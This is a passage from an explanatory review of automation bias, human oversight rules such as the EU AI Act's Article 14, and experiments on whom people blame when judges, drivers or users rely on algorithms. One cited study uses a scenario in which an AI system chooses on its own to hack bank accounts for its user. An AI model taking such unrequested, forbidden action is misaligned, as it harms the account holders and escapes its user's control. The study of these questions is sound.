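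In the judge case, an undercutting defeater might be a notice that the dates of birth on two court records don't match the defendant's. A rebutting defeater might display the defendant's perfect attendance beside the score. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for automation bias because they show the user the contrary evidence. But the undercutting notice would be more useful here, since the judge would also learn why the score conflicts with the file.

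People might come to defer to the reflection machine too. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is limited, because the machine asks questions and gives no verdict. They accept that users could answer mechanically, as people do with checklists, and suggest varying the questions according to what the user says. They also acknowledge that too many defeaters could overwhelm people or lead them to ignore every defeater. Neither tool suits decisions that people must make in seconds, such as the driver's.

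The case for defeaters rests more on what they are designed to do than on results. The experiment with arguments for and against an answer is probably the closest test of a rebutting defeater, and its result was encouraging but statistically weak. Software that can notice a mismatched date of birth could also remove the wrong court dates before calculating the score, which would make a defeater unnecessary. Defeaters are therefore most useful for doubts that software can detect but not resolve, such as whether two records belong to the same person.

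### A better screen for judges

Nielsen and colleagues think the ordinary chat window is part of the problem, because it shows one answer from one model and hides that the same question may get a different answer next time. Their main example is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), in which the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" and published the exchanges with a separate opinion. Google had replaced one of the models, Bard, three months before the ruling. When Nielsen and colleagues repeated the questions about a year later, they found that both the direction and the wording of the answers had changed between Google's models.

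One recommendation is to use tools such as ChainForge, free software that sends the same question to several models many times, shows the answers side by side and saves a dated record. For citations, a screen could highlight where the answers differ. For long documents, it could highlight the important passages and leave the rest visible, so that a summary doesn't replace the source.

In Mishra and colleagues' car experiment, some participants saw only the AI's overall price judgment, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Even so, people followed the advice more when they saw the conclusions agree. Seeing them disagree didn't change what people did. A judge who sees five models give the same answer might likewise take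 their agreement as proof, even though all five may have learned the same mistake from similar text.

Nielsen and colleagues warn against treating agreement as proof, but a warning may not be enough. The saved record of what the judge asked is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on how the judge reacts. The lawyers and an appeal court can read it and repeat the question.

### What EU law requires

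*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand the system's capacities and limitations. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. Purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, aren't high-risk. The annex also covers certain tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle safety laws.

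Courts will have to wait for these protections because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the law to 27 July 2026. The duties for systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. A vendor could give every judge a leaflet about automation bias, but if the court allows ten minutes per case, the leaflet would not give judges any more time to check the system's output.

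### Do oversight rules do more harm than good?

Ben Green, one of the researchers who interviewed the eight judges, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. An agency can answer any complaint about an algorithm by saying that a human has the final word, and when something goes wrong, it can blame that human. Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead.

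Defenders of oversight can reply that poor oversight may still be better than none. In Dane County, always following the tool would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. They can also point out that Article 14 calls for effective oversight, which regulators could test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing doesn't easily cover such requirements. A direct test would be to give judges realistic files with known errors in the scores and count how many errors they catch.

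That reply makes the case for oversight depend on evidence, which is much of what Green argues. The experiments support Green on this point, since several safeguards that sound sensible did little and the better ones still left many errors uncorrected. If a court can't show that its judges catch a reasonable share of a tool's mistakes, having a judge sign every order is a poor defence of the tool.

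### Does an explanation make the user responsible?

An explanation removes a judge's excuse of ignorance only if it puts the judge in a position to discover the error. In the experiments, many explanations left people no better at recognising wrong advice. So even if Baum and colleagues are right that users often need a suitable explanation to be directly responsible, supplying an explanation may not be enough to make them responsible.

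An unfaithful explanation may even strengthen that excuse. Suppose the instrument's software had added a fluent paragraph about the defendant's "unstable ties to the community", when the score came from the missed court dates. A judge who investigated those ties would have been careful, but would not have checked the actual basis for the score.

A judge could check a list of the missed dates against the file, so a judge who ignored the list would be more blameworthy than one who had only a number. That remains true even if most judges would have ignored it too, because people often fail to do what they are able to do. The Greek teachers, for example, could have added up the marks on the checklist in front of them.

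A vendor or court that knows about these findings and still chooses a persuasive explanation over one the judge can check makes the judge more likely to accept a wrong score. It can't then cite that explanation as proof that the judge made an informed decision.

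## Does relying on a machine change whom people blame?

Psychologists and others have used experiments to study whom people would blame. This is a separate question from whether an explanation makes a judge more blameworthy, which is about what the judge deserves.

Some arguments about responsibility depend on predictions about whom the public will blame, and surveys can test those predictions. One is that judges can avoid blame by pointing to a score. Another is that people will blame a driver for a carmaker's mistake (the moral crumple zone). But a survey can't settle who deserves blame, because most people could be wrong. They may not know the facts, or a shocking outcome may sway them.

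The results matter most to Strawson's followers, who start from how people blame one another and can treat a stable pattern in it as some evidence of when blame is fitting. Even they need to distinguish the blame people express from the blame that is fitting.

### Can a judge hide behind a score?

Some legal scholars fear that judges will follow risk scores to protect themselves. If a judge releases a defendant with a high score who then commits a crime, the record will show that the judge ignored a warning. If the judge follows the score and it is wrong, the judge can cite the score in defense. Albright found that in borderline cases in Kentucky, a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely, and suggested that judges expected part of the blame to fall on the recommendation.

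Two preregistered experiments, in which researchers recorded their predictions before analysing the data, tested whether the public would blame such judges less. The first pooled two American samples totalling about 2,800 people. Everyone read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving crash. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

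Following the algorithm did not reduce the blame a judge received. On a 100-point scale, people blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about 9 points more than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected it about 6 points more. Advice from a probation officer made a similar difference. People also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge less as a result. In the second experiment, with 1,423 new participants, the differences went in the same direction but were small enough to be due to chance. The safest reading is that the algorithm made little difference to how much people blamed the judge.

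There were exceptions. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. Only the most trusting, a minority of the sample, blamed this judge more than they would have blamed one who decided alone. In the first experiment, people who identified more strongly as Republicans blamed a judge who had the algorithm's advice slightly more, whether or not the judge followed it. People who trusted algorithms seemed to put less blame on a judge who followed one, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

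The second experiment also offers a possible reason why following the algorithm doesn't protect judges from blame. People who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment also blamed the judge more. One participant wrote of judges that "they hold the office". This view resembles the philosophers' complaint about a judge who merely passes on an algorithm's output. The evidence for this explanation is weak, though, because the difference it would explain was not statistically significant.

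The judge in these stories wrongly releases someone, whereas the one in the judge case wrongly jails someone. People might react differently to wrongly jailing someone, since a dead pedestrian is much more conspicuous than a jailed defendant who would have come back to court.

Judges may also want protection from people other than the public, such as senior judges, prosecutors and reporters. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts and describes how they use scores strategically to deal with competing pressures from their institutions. A judge might follow a score in the hope of avoiding blame, even if following it offers no protection.

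### What people hold a bail algorithm responsible for

Blame is one of several things people might mean by responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* describes two experiments, each with about 200 Americans, that distinguished eight meanings. Participants read about real defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored. In the first experiment, either an AI program or a human judge advised the judge who made the decision. In the second, the program or a human judge made the decision alone. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "The (agent) should justify their advice."

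People distinguished most clearly between humans and programs when the statements concerned the job itself. They were more willing to say that a human had the task of protecting the defendant's rights (or preventing new crimes), had the authority and skills to do it, and was obliged to see that it was done. The difference mostly disappeared when the statements concerned the outcome. People gave humans and programs similar ratings for causing the outcome, for blame and for having to compensate those harmed, although they praised humans more. The ratings for blame and compensation were the lowest of all, so their similarity doesn't mean that people blamed either humans or programs heavily.

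Participants gave answerability the highest ratings. They thought a program that makes bail decisions should justify them as much as a human judge should. Philosophers who define answerability as something people owe one another would say a program can't owe anyone an explanation. But participants may have meant only that a court shouldn't jail people based on the output of a system that gives no reasons.

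The first experiment is closer to the judge case than the second, but its questions were only about the adviser, so it doesn't show whether the judge who followed the advice got less blame. Its participants were also younger and much more liberal than Americans in general.

### Drivers and their cars

In the driver case, both the car and the driver failed to brake. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and their co-authors examined this kind of double failure in five studies published in 2020. The studies had almost 5,000 respondents, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

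The participants read about a car with a main driver and a standby driver, who was meant to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either one could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was steering safely, but the standby driver intervened and hit a pedestrian. Participants put far more blame on the standby driver, who had made the only mistake, and it made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine.

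In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing, so both were at fault. Here people blamed the human more than the machine, whichever of them was the main driver. The size of the gap varied a great deal:

| What people read | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| Short stories, repeated with a new group | 382 | 17.5 |
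| Dilemmas in which the car must hit one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Mock newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| Mock newspaper articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The human got more blame every time, as Awad and colleagues emphasise. But the gap was smallest in the only nationally representative sample, which is the best guide to what Americans think. That gap of 2.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but it may be too small to matter much.

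People also blamed the machine less when a human was present. In the second study, they gave the machine or its maker 75.6 points of blame when a fully automated car killed the pedestrian, and 59.5 when the machine was driving and a human on standby also failed to act.

These results don't support the fear that drivers will shift the blame to the car. If anything, carmakers may benefit from having a human in the driver's seat. Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers for this reason, and suggest that national regulation may have to set the safety standards. They compare this with the years before the 1960s, when carmakers were rarely liable for occupants' crash injuries because courts blamed the driver. Carmakers improved their designs only after new laws required cars to protect their occupants in a crash.

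The verdict in *Benavides* only partly fits this prediction. The jury put most of the fault on the driver, but it also awarded large punitive damages against Tesla. Jurors hear much more about a company's conduct than someone reading a short story does.

People can also blame a driver more than the car but less than they would blame the driver of an ordinary car. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. So automation may reduce a driver's blame by less than the driver's loss of control would justify, but none of these experiments measures how much reduction would be justified.

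### Assistants, instruments and independent machines

Even a very simple AI system can reduce how much responsibility people assign to the driver. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that gives warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. People rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

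After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible and the assistant 47 points more responsible if the assistant had been active. They still held the driver much more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, people rated the assistant 137 points more responsible if it had been active, giving it about as much credit as the driver. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Yet people also agreed strongly that the assistant was just a tool.

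Longin and colleagues then gave 194 other people the same crash stories, but with the warning coming from an ordinary instrument instead of an AI. They conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with a plain instrument. This is convincing for the instrument, which people held no more responsible when it was active, but less so for the driver, whose rating still fell by 17 points. That fall wasn't significant in their main statistical test, but the sample was much smaller, and 17 isn't obviously different from the earlier 28. Any working warning device may slightly reduce what people expect of a driver, whether or not it uses AI.

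People seem to treat humans and machines more alike when each acts independently. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each contributed to a harm. Participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, and this effect was about the same for humans and machines. In the last of the three studies, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

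That last result suggests that people sometimes treat blame as a fixed amount, so that blaming one party more means blaming another less. Zimmerman thinks this is a mistake. People didn't do this in the probation experiments, where blaming the algorithm didn't reduce how much they blamed the judge.

Blame may also depend on who decided what to do. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story in which an AI system makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. When the user had asked for the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. In a version that also mentioned the AI's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but they did not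 see the AI as less of a cause.

If this pattern holds in court, people should mostly blame the judge, who chose to detain the defendant. The pattern is harder to apply to the driver, who let the car steer and brake but had a duty to supervise it. The user in the hacking story had no such duty. This may help explain why experiments on blame have produced conflicting results. Carro and Lagnado cite two experiments on autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the humans less than the machines, while Awad and colleagues found the reverse.

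### Do explanations move blame towards the machine or away from it?

Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues tested explanations with 911 people in two experiments about picking mushrooms. Participants decided from photographs which mushrooms were safe to eat, with advice from an AI app. They then imagined giving a friend a mushroom that the app had wrongly recommended, and the friend falling ill. They rated from 1 to 7 how much blame they and the app each deserved.

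In the first experiment, one group saw only the app's verdicts. The other also saw a heatmap of each photograph and similar example pictures. The group that saw these explanations blamed the app less (3.72 compared with 4.15) but didn't blame themselves significantly more.

The second experiment tested three kinds of explanation separately, and none significantly changed how much people blamed the app or themselves. The claim that explanations reduce blame of AI therefore rests on one small effect, found only in the first experiment. That effect may have come from combining two explanations, or it may have been chance.

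Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations could have the opposite effect. Their concern is with explanations that software produces after a decision:

1. Blaming someone is partly a response to their reasons for acting.
2. A system that explains its decision seems to have had reasons. It may also seem more capable, and so better able to have prevented the harm.
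3. People may therefore blame the system, and overlook the company that built it.

Lima and colleagues add that explanations can shift blame onto the people a system makes decisions about. If a bank's software lists the changes that would have got an applicant a loan, the applicant may seem to have controlled the result, even if those changes were impossible to make. Companies could exploit both effects to avoid blame. Lima and colleagues would prefer systems that people can understand from the start, with rules that keep designers responsible.

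The mushroom experiments don't support the first part of this argument, since explanations never increased blame of the app. But those explanations were heatmaps, which look nothing like a person's reasons. A language model that writes "I recommended detention because..." might seem much more like someone who can be at fault, so the argument still needs testing with explanations of that kind.

The worry about applicants can also apply to the judge case. The explanation "With no missed court dates, the score would be low" sounds as if the defendant could have avoided detention by coming to court, even though the defendant had never missed a date.

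### Is blaming the machine just scapegoating?

Scapegoating means moving blame onto a less powerful or less culpable target, which protects whoever is really at fault. Many scholars think people do this when they blame a computer. If a hospital says the algorithm made the decision, for example, people may not ask who chose the algorithm or decided to rely on it.

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that AI can't be morally responsible, because it has no moral understanding and can't make amends. But they think it is a mistake to dismiss people who blame it. They propose treating such blame as a sign of what went wrong, and distinguish three kinds of complaint:

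- Ignorance: people say they don't know how the system works. This points to a lack of transparency.
- Diminished control: people say the system ignored them or left them no choice. This suggests that an institution has given the system too much authority.
- Condemnation: people say the system did something that no system should be allowed to do. This points to a broken moral or safety norm, and perhaps to failures by several people.

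Killoran and Park's main example is a lawsuit that families of deceased patients filed in 2023 against the American insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to refuse care that doctors had approved, knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate, and counted on very few patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made the decisions and used the algorithm only as a guide. On Killoran and Park's approach, investigators should ask who decided to use nH Predict, what those people knew, and whether the human reviewers could really overrule it, rather than whether the algorithm itself is to blame.

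This is a sensible way to handle complaints, and it would help in the judge case. If a defendant says nobody can explain the score, the court should look at its contract with the vendor. If judges say they can't depart from the score, the court should check how it treats those who do. Judges can use that complaint as an excuse, though, so the court should verify it before accepting it.

The proposal has a more serious weakness when a human is close to the accident. If people mostly blame the driver, they may say little about the car, and investigators who rely on complaints could conclude that nothing is wrong with it. Public blame also depends on what people have heard. The families of those killed in the two Ford crashes could hardly have complained about the 65 mph cut-off before investigators described it. Killoran and Park argue for the proposal but don't test it. One test would be to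 compare what people said soon after a number of accidents with what investigators eventually found.

The mushroom experiments found little evidence that users made the app a scapegoat. In the second experiment, people blamed themselves about as much as the app. Those who blamed the app more did not blame themselves less, but they did tend to blame its developers more. Some of them may have blamed the app as a way of blaming the people who made it.

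### Do users feel less responsible?

Users who feel less responsible may take less care, however much blame they deserve. According to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), partial automation can weaken drivers' sense of responsibility for what the car does, even though they remain legally accountable. Experiments suggest that this effect depends on how much choice the user has left and on what the machine is compared with.

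In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants had up to seven seconds to choose a response. An AI system left six, four, two or one of the six possible responses available and greyed out any others as unsafe. The last emergency always ended in a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

People left with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The people with one option made the best decisions before the final crash, because the system had left them only the correct option. A design that improves safety can therefore weaken the sense of responsibility that human oversight is supposed to preserve. Faas and colleagues warn designers not to solve this by adding meaningless options, since choosing between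 a good option and a useless one isn't real oversight.

The judge and the driver both had a real alternative. If they are like these participants, they would still feel responsible after following the machine. But people who must choose within seven seconds know that the choice is theirs, while a driver who has not had to act for months may not feel they have a choice to make until it is too late.

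Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, found that working with AI can even make people feel more responsible. In three of their four studies, participants imagined belonging to a two-member team at a bank. The team had handled loans wrongly, for example by discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants assigned themselves 7 to 10 points more responsibility, out of 100, when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human. Outside observers also held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, probably because people thought the AI had less freedom to choose.

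Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister these studies, and they compared an AI teammate with a human one, not with working alone. A judge might therefore still feel less responsible with a score than without one, even if more responsible than after taking a colleague's advice. Participants also hadn't really harmed a loan applicant, so accepting responsibility had no consequences for them.

### What invented scenarios leave out

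Awad and colleagues note that people's answers about a hypothetical case don't always match what they do in a real one, though the mismatch appears mostly when people predict their own behaviour and less when they judge someone else's. If so, their results about drivers deserve more confidence than the studies in which people imagined their own mistakes at a bank or with a mushroom.

A short story also supplies facts that people in a real case have to argue about. Participants are told that both drivers made a mistake, whereas after the Texas crash of June 2026 the public didn't know why the driver had pressed the accelerator. Participants also don't see photographs of the victim, read the company's advertising or discuss the case with eleven other jurors. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* cites an analysis of social media comments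 on automated vehicle crashes, in which people blamed the drivers, the automated systems and also the publicity about the vehicles, which a short story leaves out.

Finally, people don't always punish more when they assign more blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people rated a decision-maker as slightly less responsible for following advice from a human than from an AI, but they didn't punish the decision-maker any less. In the probation experiments, the extra blame for judges who had advice made no detectable difference to whether people would vote for them.
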